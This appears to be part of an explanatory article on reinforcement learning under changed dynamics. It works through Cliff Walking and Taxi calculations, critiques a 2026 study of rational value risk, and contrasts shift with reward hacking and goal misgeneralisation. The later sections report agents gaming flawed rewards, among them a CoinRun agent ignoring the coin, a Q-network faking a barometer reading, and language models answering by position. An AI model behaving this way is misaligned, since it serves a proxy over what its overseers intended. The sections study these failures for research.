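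*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that an agent that knows the true values almost completely may still be unable to tell which policy to use. In the paper's example, the agent first chooses between two actions. Each leads, through one of many intermediate states, to a different final state. Both final states are worth 1 to an agent that knows what to do there, but the records include the right action for only one of them. The intermediate states all have the same true value, so the agent cannot use the values to tell which first action leads to that final state.

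The agent in this example has only four candidate value functions, and the records cover the best policy well. Even so, the number of records it needs grows with the square root of the number of states, unless a small difference in the first reward reveals the answer sooner. A value function gives the return of an agent that acts correctly from then on, and an agent whose records have poor coverage may not know how to act correctly.

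### When the errors cancel

In the cliff task, errors in the learned values can raise the agent's return in deployment. In training, an agent that has just stepped up from S needs 12 more steps if it goes right along the edge and 14 if it goes up to the higher route. If the learned value of going up is just over 1 too high and that of going right is just over 1 too low, the agent goes up. This mistake lowers its return by 2 in training but raises it by about 9 in deployment with a slip probability of 0.01.

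The table assumes the same errors in every edge square above the cliff, so the agent also steps back up after a slip. On the higher row, moving right and moving down tie in training, and the table assumes that the agent moves right.

| | Same dynamics (no slips) | Changed dynamics (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact values** | Edge route: value −13, regret 0 | Edge route: value −24.25, regret about 9 |
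| **Values wrong by just over 1** | Higher route: value −15, regret 2 | Higher route: value −15.2, regret about 0 |

Whether the errors help depends on their signs. If the signs were reversed, the agent would stay on the edge and gain nothing. SARSA produces helpful errors once the agent stops exploring, because its learned values still allow for exploratory falls.

In the robot example, errors of the same size can lead to very different outcomes. With a new battery that never drains, exact training values lead the robot to the corridor, with a regret of 5. Errors of just over 0.25 in those values can instead send it to the basement, which is the best choice, or make it wait, with a regret of 15. Waiting has a regret of only 2.5 in training, but it is a much worse mistake when searching carries no risk. The regret of 15 is therefore twice the sum of the separate losses, 2.5 from the wrong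 values and 5 from the new battery.

### What more data, larger networks and longer training can fix

If they work as intended, all three reduce approximation error, which moves the agent from the bottom row of the table to the top. Under changed dynamics, its regret would then rise from about 0 to about 9. More training in the same simulator cannot move it from the right-hand column to the left. Similarly, in Qian and colleagues' bound, the term for sampling error vanishes as the number of training episodes grows without limit, but the terms for changed starting states and transitions remain.

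Approximation error can also persist with plenty of data. Many algorithms repeatedly fit a Q function to targets that they calculate from their previous estimate. Jiang and Xie describe a known case in which this process diverges even with unlimited data, although the algorithm could represent the true values exactly. The algorithm may be unable to represent the intermediate targets, and using a more flexible set of functions can make this problem worse.

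In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale on four difficult simulated robot tasks. They used up to a billion recorded transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and checked that the data had good coverage. None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest, moving eight cubes. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks, but performance often levelled off well short of full success.

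Park and colleagues attribute much of this to errors that accumulate over long horizons. In a simpler task, a chain of states where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start, they compared targets computed one step ahead with targets computed 64 steps ahead. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its Q values, and these grew with distance from the goal. Looking further ahead at each update also improved results on many of the robot tasks. But it is not always safe. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from short segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

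The benefit of extra data depends on where they come from as well as how much there is. In the coverage example, halving the error in common states lowers the average deployment error from 3.07 to 3.04, while halving the error in rare states lowers it to 1.57. An engineer can collect more data on rare states in the simulator, for instance by starting episodes in those states. These data still reflect the simulator's dynamics, so they reduce ε but not Δ. Reducing Δ requires a simulator closer to the deployment environment, or data from that environment.

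## What did the 2026 experiments on Taxi and Cliff Walking find?

The calculations for Cliff Walking and Taxi assumed either exact values or a few errors chosen for convenience. Qian and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh trained neural networks on both grids and measured how far the agents' decisions were from the best ones. In their paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, they report that changed dynamics made the agents less rational, and that regularisation (methods that limit how freely a network can fit its data) and domain randomisation (training on many versions of the environment) made them more rational.

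The evidence for these claims is mixed. The agents trained with noise and were deployed without it, which is a milder change on these grids than the reverse. Most of the measured effect probably comes from imperfect learning.

### How the paper measures rationality

Qian and colleagues call an action *perfectly rational* if no other action has a higher true value in deployment, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Any worse action has a *rational value loss*. If Q† stands for the best achievable values under the deployment dynamics, the loss of action a in state s is

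loss(s, a) = max Q†(s, ·) − Q†(s, a).

The *expected rational value risk*, R(π), is the sum of these losses over an episode of H steps, averaged over the states the policy visits in deployment. It equals the policy's deployment regret. For example, an agent that takes the higher route in Cliff Walking without noise loses 2 by going up at a square where it should have gone right. Its other steps lose nothing, so its risk is 2, the difference between 15 steps and 13.

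The *empirical rational value risk*, R̂(π), is the counterpart for training. It takes the states that came up in T training episodes, looks at what the policy would do in each, and calculates the losses with Q*, the best achievable values under the training dynamics. The *rational risk gap* is the difference between the two:

gap = |R(π) − R̂(π)|.

Most of the experiments measure this gap, which is not the same as regret. An agent whose mistakes are equally harmful in training and deployment has a gap of zero, however bad its decisions are. The gap is an absolute value, so a large one can mean that the agent's decisions are either much worse or much better in deployment than in training. The training states also include those from early episodes, when the agent acted almost at random, so a gap can appear even if the dynamics never change.

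### Reading the bound

The theory splits the gap into an *extrinsic* part, which comes from the change in environment, and an *intrinsic* part, which comes from learning with a finite number of episodes collected by a policy that kept changing. In their lay summary for the conference, Qian and colleagues call these sources shifts between environments and deficiencies of the model and algorithm.

The bound on the gap holds with 95% probability and is the sum of five terms, plus a sixth when the true values are unknown. In the table, W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, p₀ and p are the starting states and transitions in training, the dagger marks their counterparts in deployment, and A is the number of actions.

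| Term | What it accounts for | Does more training shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2L_s·H·W₁(p₀†, p₀) | Changed starting states | No |
| 2H²·L_s(L_p + 1)·W₁(p†, p) | Changed transitions | No |
| 2L_Π·H·√(2 log A) | The final policy differs from the earlier ones that collected the data | No |
| 4 × the sum of the Rademacher complexities at each step | Flexibility of the set of value functions | Not guaranteed |
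| 6H²·√(log(80H)/2T) | Chance in which states the agent met | Yes |
| 2Hε | Errors of up to ε in the learned values | Only if ε falls |

The constant L_s limits the difference in value between nearby states, L_p limits how far a change in transitions can shift the distribution of visited states, and L_Π limits how far a change of policy can shift the average value. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a set of functions can match random labels on the sampled states. A set that can match almost any labels can also fit noise in the data.

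The term for changed transitions contains H² because the change has two harmful effects, and each, summed over an episode, grows with the square of the episode's length. The states that the policy visits in deployment drift further from the training states at every step, and an action's value changes more when more steps are left.

The sixth term, 2Hε, applies when the empirical risk is calculated with the learned values instead of Q*. As in the earlier bound for a greedy agent, each of the H steps can add an error of up to 2ε. This version of the risk is easy to calculate but is of little use for evaluating a greedy agent. Because the agent always picks the action with the highest learned value, its measured loss is zero in every state, however poor the learned values are. Only ε then reflects the errors in those values, and nobody can determine ε without knowing Q*.

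### How tight is the bound?

The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Taxi's rewards range from −10 to 20, so one has to rescale them before applying the bound. With Taxi's usual limit of 200 steps and the 5,000 training episodes in the experiments, the bound's fifth term alone is about 7,500, although no policy can have a deployment regret above 200 on the rescaled rewards. Bringing this term down to 200 would take about 7 million episodes. Qian and colleagues measured a gap of 35.34 on Taxi for an agent without regularisation, which is about 1.2 on the same scale.

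The third term stays the same however long training lasts. For Taxi's six actions, it is about 757 × L_Π, which exceeds the largest possible regret whenever L_Π is above 0.26. Qian and colleagues state this limitation in a corollary about what remains as the number of episodes approaches infinity.

Some of the proof's assumptions also fit the experiments poorly. The proof requires a smooth value function, but the value function is not smooth near the cliff. It also requires the policy to change very slowly from one episode to the next. For 5,000 episodes and four actions, it allows a change of only about 0.0000002 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The agents in the experiments choose almost greedily, so they switch actions as soon as a different action has the highest learned value. Such a switch exceeds the permitted change by many orders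 of magnitude.

For these reasons, the bound is better read as a list of possible sources of loss than as an estimate of their size. Its form suggests that regularisation and domain randomisation should each reduce the gap, and that a larger change in the environment should increase it. The experiments test these three hypotheses.

### The design of the experiments

The agents were deep Q-networks, and each trained for 5,000 episodes. The exploration rate started at 100% and fell to 5% over the first 3,000 episodes. The researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

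Qian and colleagues made the dynamics differ between training and deployment by adding noise to the agent's actions in training. With a probability of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%, the training environment replaced the agent's chosen action with one drawn at random from all available actions. In deployment, the environment always carried out the chosen action. The tests of regularisation and domain randomisation used 10% noise in training, and an appendix repeats them with 25%.

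Both grids are small enough for the researchers to compute Q* and Q† exactly, by working backwards from the last step of an episode. The measured losses therefore do not depend on the accuracy of the network's own estimates. In most deep reinforcement learning experiments, the best possible value is unknown, so researchers can only compare one trained agent with another.

Only the transitions differed between training and deployment. The experiments therefore don't test the bound's term for changed starting states.

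### What the agents did

On both grids, the gap grew as noise in training increased. Qian and colleagues call this a clear positive correlation and say it fully supports the hypothesis that changed environments harm rationality.

Three kinds of regularisation reduced the gap. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals within each layer of the network, worked well on Taxi. *Weight normalisation*, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, was more effective on Cliff Walking. The paper gives the most detail on *ℓ2 regularisation*, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights and so favours small weights. The next table shows the gap and the average episode reward at each penalty strength.

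| ℓ2 strength | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 ± 5.71 | −16.16 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 |
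| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 |

The strongest penalty, 10⁻³, gave the smallest gap on both grids, cutting it by 57% on Taxi and 27% on Cliff Walking. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five seeds, a reduction as large as the one on Cliff Walking would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006, Welch's t-test). The evidence on Taxi is weaker (p ≈ 0.12) because the results without regularisation varied widely between seeds. On both grids, 10⁻³ was the best of five strengths tested in the same experiment, so the true reduction is probably somewhat smaller (the optimiser's curse).

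The other rows fit the theory less well. If ℓ2 regularisation works by making the network less flexible, a weaker penalty should have a weaker effect. But on Taxi, a penalty 10,000 times weaker than the best one did almost as well. On Cliff Walking, penalties of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ left the gap almost unchanged, while 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ reduced it. With only five seeds, some of this pattern and some of the apparent benefit may be noise.

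There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. The complexity term concerns the true values of the actions that the available policies would choose, and a penalty on the weights can affect the set of these values only by restricting the policies. But a greedy policy depends only on which of the network's outputs is largest, so halving all the outputs doesn't change the policy. Smaller weights therefore need not mean a smaller set of policies.

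Domain randomisation reduced the gap on both grids, more so on Cliff Walking. Qian and colleagues derive this hypothesis from the bound on the extrinsic part of the gap, but in their conclusion they say that domain randomisation reduces the intrinsic part. The experiment measures only the total gap, so it can't settle which is right. The code's documentation gives an example of training "with domain randomisation" that sets the training noise to 30%, the same kind of change that is harmful according to the third hypothesis. The full experiment has its own scripts and may do something different. Randomising the amount of noise would most plausibly help by including some training with little or no noise, as in deployment.

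### Is the gap a good guide to performance?

Qian and colleagues report that the gap and the reward correlate at −0.40 to −0.55 on Taxi and −0.32 to −0.56 on Cliff Walking. These are moderate negative correlations, though they call them strong. The two measures share about 10% of their variance at a correlation of −0.32 and about 31% at −0.56.

In the table's averages, the penalty with the highest reward did not have the smallest gap on either grid. On Cliff Walking, a penalty of 10⁻⁶ raised the average reward from −96.34 to −41.84 but reduced the gap only from 206.67 to 206.66. On Taxi, the penalty with the highest reward, 10⁻⁵, had the largest gap of the five penalties.

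The gap can also be small because the agent fails quickly. In an appendix, Qian and colleagues give this as the reason the gap starts out small on Cliff Walking under one version of their measure. At first, the agent soon falls off the cliff, which ends the episode before losses can add up over many steps. When the agent learns to avoid the cliff but can't yet find the goal, episodes become longer and the gap rises. It falls again once the agent reaches the goal. An agent in the second stage therefore has a larger gap than one that falls almost immediately, even though it has learned something useful.

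This explanation also implies that the experiments used a nonstandard version of Cliff Walking. Under the standard rules, as *QnRL* (2026) describes them, a fall returns the agent to the start and the episode continues. If a fall ended the episode in these experiments, the Cliff Walking gaps may not be comparable with results from the standard grid.

### How much of the gap comes from the changed dynamics?

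One way to estimate this is to imagine an agent that learned perfectly. With 10% noise on Cliff Walking, this agent faces the same risk as one that explores 10% of the time. Under the standard rules, the best policy in training takes the higher route and earns about −21 on average. The same policy earns −15 in deployment, where there is no noise, so its value rises by about 6. Its deployment regret is 2.

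On Taxi, the effect should be even smaller. Random actions slow every trip, and some are illegal attempts to pick up or drop off the passenger. But taking a longer route would do little to reduce either problem, so a policy that is best with 10% noise should also be close to the best without it.

The loss from following the best training policy in the wrong environment is about 2 on one grid and close to 0 on the other, too small to explain the measured gaps of 206.67 and 35.34. Most of each gap must come from agents that hadn't found the best training policy, or from the way the measure handles training states.

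The rewards support this explanation. The best possible average on Cliff Walking is −13 without noise and about −21 with 10% noise, while the agents without regularisation averaged −96.34. On Taxi without noise, a perfect agent earns at least 3 in every episode, but the agents averaged −42.84. Unless these averages include many early episodes with a lot of exploration, the agents still had much to learn, although Qian and colleagues write that all setups "run reasonably well in terms of reward".

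Regularisation could then have helped mainly by improving learning. On Cliff Walking, every strength of ℓ2 regularisation raised the reward to between −41 and −44. Better learning is useful, but a method can provide it without preparing the agent any better for a change in dynamics.

The gap's growth with noise is similarly ambiguous. An agent trained with 70% noise faces a larger change when the noise disappears, but it also has a harder problem to learn, since only 30% of its chosen actions are certain to take effect. It may therefore learn less from the same 5,000 episodes. Testing each agent in its own noisy training environment as well would help separate the two explanations. If an agent trained with 70% noise also has high regret there, the change in dynamics can't account for all of its poor decisions.

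Part of the growth may follow from the definition of the gap, because more noise can widen it even if the agent makes the same mistakes. Suppose an agent's policy is to step into the cliff from some edge square. In deployment, this earns an immediate reward 99 lower than a step to the right. In training with 70% noise, the environment overrides both choices equally often, so the expected difference is only 30% of 99, or 29.7. The same mistake adds 99 to one side of the comparison and 29.7 to the other, before counting later rewards. With 10% noise, the figures are 99 and 89.1.

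### Weighting by the optimal policy's visits

The expected risk equals deployment regret only if it averages over the states the agent visits. The February 2026 preprint by Qian and colleagues instead averaged over the states the best policy would visit. The ICML version averages over the states the agent visits and moves the earlier measure to an appendix as a special case. Their published code has separate scripts for the two versions.

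Adding up losses over the squares the best policy visits, instead of those the agent visits, can give a very different result. Suppose an agent follows the higher route and would step up from any edge square above the cliff. Without noise, it makes a mistake on only one square it visits, so its regret is 2. The best policy passes through eleven squares where this agent would go up instead of right, at a loss of 2 each, so the other measure gives 22. If the agent would instead go right from the ten of those squares it never visits, that measure would give 2, even though the agent would still take the same path.

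According to the appendix, the gap in this version "has a negative correlation with the environment shifts". Read literally, this means larger changes in the environment went with smaller gaps, the opposite of the main result. The sentence may be a slip, since the next one describes the appendix results as consistent with the main analysis, and the preprint, which used the same weighting, reported that changes in the environment did harm. If the sentence is correct, the study's third conclusion depends on which states are counted. In the appendix, ℓ2 regularisation and domain randomisation also still reduced the gap with 25% noise.

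### Which findings hold up

The definition of expected risk works well. When it uses the states the agent itself visits, it breaks regret down into losses at particular decisions, and researchers can calculate expected risk exactly on a small grid. Separating the effect of a changed environment from that of imperfect learning is also useful, although the experiments measure only the sum of the two effects.

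The regularisation hypothesis has the best support of the three, mainly from the strongest ℓ2 penalty on Cliff Walking. The results suggest that regularisation helped these networks learn on these grids, but there is much less evidence that it protects an agent against changed dynamics. In the environment-shift experiments, agents trained with more noise had larger gaps, but the results don't show how much of the increase came from the mismatch.

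The experiments also covered only one algorithm on two small grids. According to *LLM Rationality*, a later paper on He's website, the results "do not apply directly" to reasoning by large language models.

### Clean training and noisy deployment

A test of the more harmful direction would use the same grids, but train without noise and add it in deployment. Calculation suggests that with 10% noise in deployment on Cliff Walking, the edge route would earn about −46 and the best policy about −21. The regret would be about 25, compared with 2 when the same noise is present only in training.

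Qian and colleagues list no such experiment in their published code, although it would require only a small change to the design. Four studies of related cases by other researchers bear on what to expect.

*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) used a version of Cliff Walking in which the agent occasionally moves to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers calculated two policies, one that was best for these dynamics and one that was best for the worst dynamics within a permitted range. The first stayed next to the cliff despite a small chance of falling, while the second mostly kept away from the edge. A change in dynamics can therefore alter the best route even when training already includes some noise.

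*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) came closer to the missing experiment. It compared ordinary Q-learning with a version designed to withstand changes in the environment. The researchers trained both on Cliff Walking for 3 million steps with an environment parameter p set to 0.5, then tested them with p between 0.5 and 0.9. The robust policies also did better in the original environment, so ordinary Q-learning had probably not found the best policy for it. As in the Edinburgh study, imperfect learning makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing the environment.

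The third result points the other way. In *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), researchers at MIT, Harvard and Yale added controlled amounts of noise to the transitions of existing environments. They found that when agents were tested with noise, those trained without it could outperform those trained with it. The title is an analogy to practising tennis indoors before playing outside in the wind.

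This result is consistent with the calculation for the cliff, where an agent that learned perfectly with noise would beat one that learned perfectly without it. Real agents don't learn perfectly, and noise can make learning harder, so an agent from a clean environment can have high regret while one from a noisy environment has even higher regret. Comparing two trained agents shows which training method worked better, but not how far either agent falls short of the best policy.

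Evidence from simulated robots is similar. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that policies trained without noise got worse rapidly when noise was added in testing. Training a simulated walking robot with noise did not clearly improve its performance in noisy tests. Some of these experiments added noise to the robot's observations rather than its movements, so the results are only partly about changed dynamics.

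The missing experiment would therefore need to compare three policies at each level of deployment noise: one learned without noise, one learned with the same noise, and the exact best policy. Comparing the two learned policies would show which kind of training works better, and comparing each with the best policy would give its regret. The experiment should also test the agents throughout training, not only at the end. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) did this for Frozen Lake, another grid problem, by averaging the reward over 500 runs in a changed environment after each training episode.

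On Cliff Walking, repeated testing could show whether further training makes deployment worse. An agent that learns without noise should improve in deployment while it is still learning to reach the goal. If it then moves from the higher route to the edge, its training value will rise by 2, but its value in deployment with 10% noise should fall by about 25.

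## Is the fault in the dynamics, the reward or the learned goal?

An agent that learns the edge route and then falls off the cliff because the floor is slippery was given the right reward but trained under different dynamics. Two other failures can look the same to an operator, who sees only a policy that did well in training and does badly in use. In *reward hacking*, the dynamics stay the same but the reward is wrong. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but the policy has learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. It matters which failure has occurred, because correcting the reward won't fix an inaccurate simulator, or vice versa.

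### A wrong reward under fixed dynamics

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ has

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The environment and the set of policies are fixed. The definition has the same form as a value inversion, but it compares two rewards under one set of dynamics instead of one reward under two.

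"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If engineers reward it only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. If they reward it for the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks a worse policy above a better one, even though it omits the kitchen. The rooms' exact values can also matter. A reward of 1 per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the robot would then clean the attic and bedroom rather than the more valuable kitchen.

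The safe cases exist because the robot has only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value.

They also say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even if training would never find the policy that the owner would prefer, such as one that makes a dishwashing robot solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving.

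On paper, an engineer can restate any single inversion from changed dynamics as an error in the reward, but the practical remedies still differ.

### A right reward and a wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

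Only the starting states had changed. The reward was correct throughout, and each action had the same effects as before. A policy that goes to the coin would have been best in both settings, but training could not distinguish it from one that goes to the end, much as in Taxi it could not distinguish two equally good first moves. The slippery cliff differs because no policy there is best both with and without slips.

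Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned. Their algorithm trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state. The critic gave much higher values to states at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An actor that followed the critic's values would have stopped at the wall, but the agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, so it is misleading to say that the agent had one learned goal.

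When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often. This remedy worked less well in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept heading for the upper right corner even when the cheese could be anywhere in a fairly large region around that corner.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account of which levels help. It calls a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is best for the proxy goal can fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, C is 0.5, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in training, so an algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the best value could produce it. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing,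 the same policy can lose more than 0.45 there. The paper's theorem shows only that this is possible, and the CoinRun agents did better than this worst case. The paper's remedy, minimax regret, trains the agent on levels where its regret is high, which requires a correct reward on those levels.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked which proxy an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. These results come from one type of network and one algorithm, with one training run per agent.

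Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on questions whose correct answer was always labelled A. The reward was correct for every question, but the models learned to choose by position.

A policy's value in training and in deployment can diverge even if the agent knows the dynamics. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a proof that an agent which performs well across enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, and agents with different goals can behave identically in training and differently elsewhere.

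### How a reward can absorb the training dynamics

A reward function can contain assumptions about the training environment, so keeping the same function when an agent moves to new dynamics may give it the wrong reward.

The simplest case is a reward table with one number for each state and action. A step right beside the cliff never fails in training, so its entry is −1. At a slip probability of 0.01, falls lower the step's true average reward to −1.99, but the entry stays at −1. Skalse and colleagues also reduce rewards to one number per state and action, which is harmless in their work because the dynamics never change.

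*Shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to speed up learning, can introduce the same problem. In *potential-based shaping*, engineers choose a number Φ for each state and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to every reward. An agent that moves to a better state earns a bonus and has to pay it back if it returns. Suppose Φ is the training value function of the cliff grid, which is −13 at the start and 0 at the goal. With no discounting, everything between the start and the goal cancels, and every policy that reaches the goal gains exactly 13. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same whatever the dynamics are. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that, without knowledge of the dynamics, no other kind of added reward is sure to preserve the best policy.

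The guarantee depends on using the state that the agent actually reaches. If engineers instead average over the states it would have reached in training, the shaped reward for an action becomes its training *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. On the edge of the cliff, a step right has an advantage of 0, a step up −2, and a step down between −102 and −111.

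The table compares four rewards on the cliff, with and without slips. The last column gives the route an agent would choose after retraining with that reward at q = 0.01.

| Reward | Edge, no slips | Higher, no slips | Edge, q = 0.01 | Higher, q = 0.01 | Choice after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −13 | −15 | −24.25 | −15.20 | Higher |
| True reward with potential-based shaping | 0 | −2 | −11.25 | −2.20 | Higher |
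| Average training reward for each action | −13 | −15 | −13.78 | −15.20 | Edge |
| Training advantage of each action | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2.20 | Edge |

The potential-based reward and the advantage give the same number for every move when there are no slips, so training in the simulator could not reveal which one the engineers had used. When the agent can slip, the two differ on the edge. The potential-based reward penalizes each fall. The advantage gives 0 for choosing to step right, wherever the agent lands, and 0 for each step of the new attempt. Under the advantage, the edge route therefore scores 0 however often the agent falls, while the higher route scores −2 for the step up and another −2 each time the agent climbs back after a slip.

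Retraining with the true reward removes the policy's regret of about 9. Retraining with the advantage as the reward leaves the agent on the edge, even at q = 0.1, where the higher route is far better. This follows from a theorem in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). If the highest reward available in every state is 0, then under any dynamics no policy can earn more than 0 in total, so an agent that always takes an action with reward 0 is already optimal.

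### Where such rewards come from

Methods that learn a reward from people can accidentally reward an agent with something close to its old advantage. Knox and colleagues consider people who compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Suppose both clips show two steps at −1 each, but the agent walks towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. The rewards are equal, yet most people would prefer the first clip because its decisions are better. If people judge decisions this way, the algorithm learns an approximation of the advantage and treats it as a reward.

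If the dynamics don't change, this mistake can be harmless or even helpful, because the exact advantage has the same best policies as the true reward and makes them easier to learn. Knox and colleagues recommend skipping the extra training and taking the action with the highest learned advantage. On the slippery cliff, this method would also choose the edge.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of their method recovers the expert's advantage, which they call "heavily entangled" with the training dynamics. They compared it with a version whose reward depends only on the state. In one test, they learned a reward for running forwards with a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl with its hind legs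 and scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for copying the old policy and 315.5 for training on the true reward. Removing the old dynamics from the reward therefore helped a great deal, but the agent still scored less than half of what it could with the true reward.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a learned reward may be a poor guide under new dynamics. Many data sources, including the behaviour of an optimal expert, depend on the reward only through its average over the next states in training, so changing the reward without changing this average has no effect on the data. Wherever the dynamics change, such a change to the reward can give an action any average reward in deployment.

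On the cliff, for instance, no attempt to step right ends in a fall during training, so an expert's demonstrations are consistent with a reward of −100, 0 or +599 for that event. At q = 0.01, a reward of +599 would make each step right worth 5 on average. The theorem applies only to rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to states and actions removes the freedom to choose a separate reward for falling, but it leads back to the table with −1 for every step right.

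### Paying for means as if they were ends

A reward based on value rather than advantage can fail even if the dynamics don't change. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study rewards that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common* state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an *instrumental* state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to a *terminal* state, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The agent aims for a high average reward per step.

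With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the best policy always moves on and averages 0.97 per step. Under that policy, the instrumental state is worth 97 more than the common state, because the reward of 100 is one step away. Now suppose the reward function is 95% true reward and 5% value. Relative to the common state, it gives 3.9 in the instrumental state and about 100 in the terminal state. An agent that always moves on averages about 1.0 of this reward per step, while one that stays in the instrumental state gets 3.9. Training therefore produces an agent that stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

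Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The first is that the agent cannot often visit some states with a high reward. The second is that other states have a high value and are easy to stay in but have a reward well below average. Their proof covers only the three-state example. As evidence from a more complex environment, they cite an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

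Whether this flawed reward does any harm depends on the dynamics. Suppose the reward is correct except that it gives 5 in the instrumental state. With ε = 0.01, staying there yields 5 per step and moving on yields about 1. With ε = 0.5, moving on yields about 26, so the agent behaves as intended. Engineers could test the reward in a fast simulator, find nothing wrong, and then retrain the agent in a slower environment where the same reward fails. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because an agent that stays where it is gains no potential.

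### The dog and the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) describes a failure in which the reward is right and the dynamics don't change. A dog wants to go for a walk. It earns 8 for going without a coat in the sun, 4 for wearing one in the rain, and −8 if it chooses wrongly. It loses 1 for each step it waits. High air pressure brings sun 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high" but doesn't affect the weather.

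After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82%, and going out without a coat is worth 5.12 on average. After the dog presses the button, the chance of sun is 50%, and going out without a coat is worth 0 on average. Waiting for a genuine high reading therefore earns about 4.1 on average, while pressing the button whenever the reading is low earns about 2.1.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to wait every time and averaged 4.15. A deep Q-network learned to press the button every time and averaged 2.05. The Q-network had found the best strategy in all ten runs of a version where it could observe the pressure.

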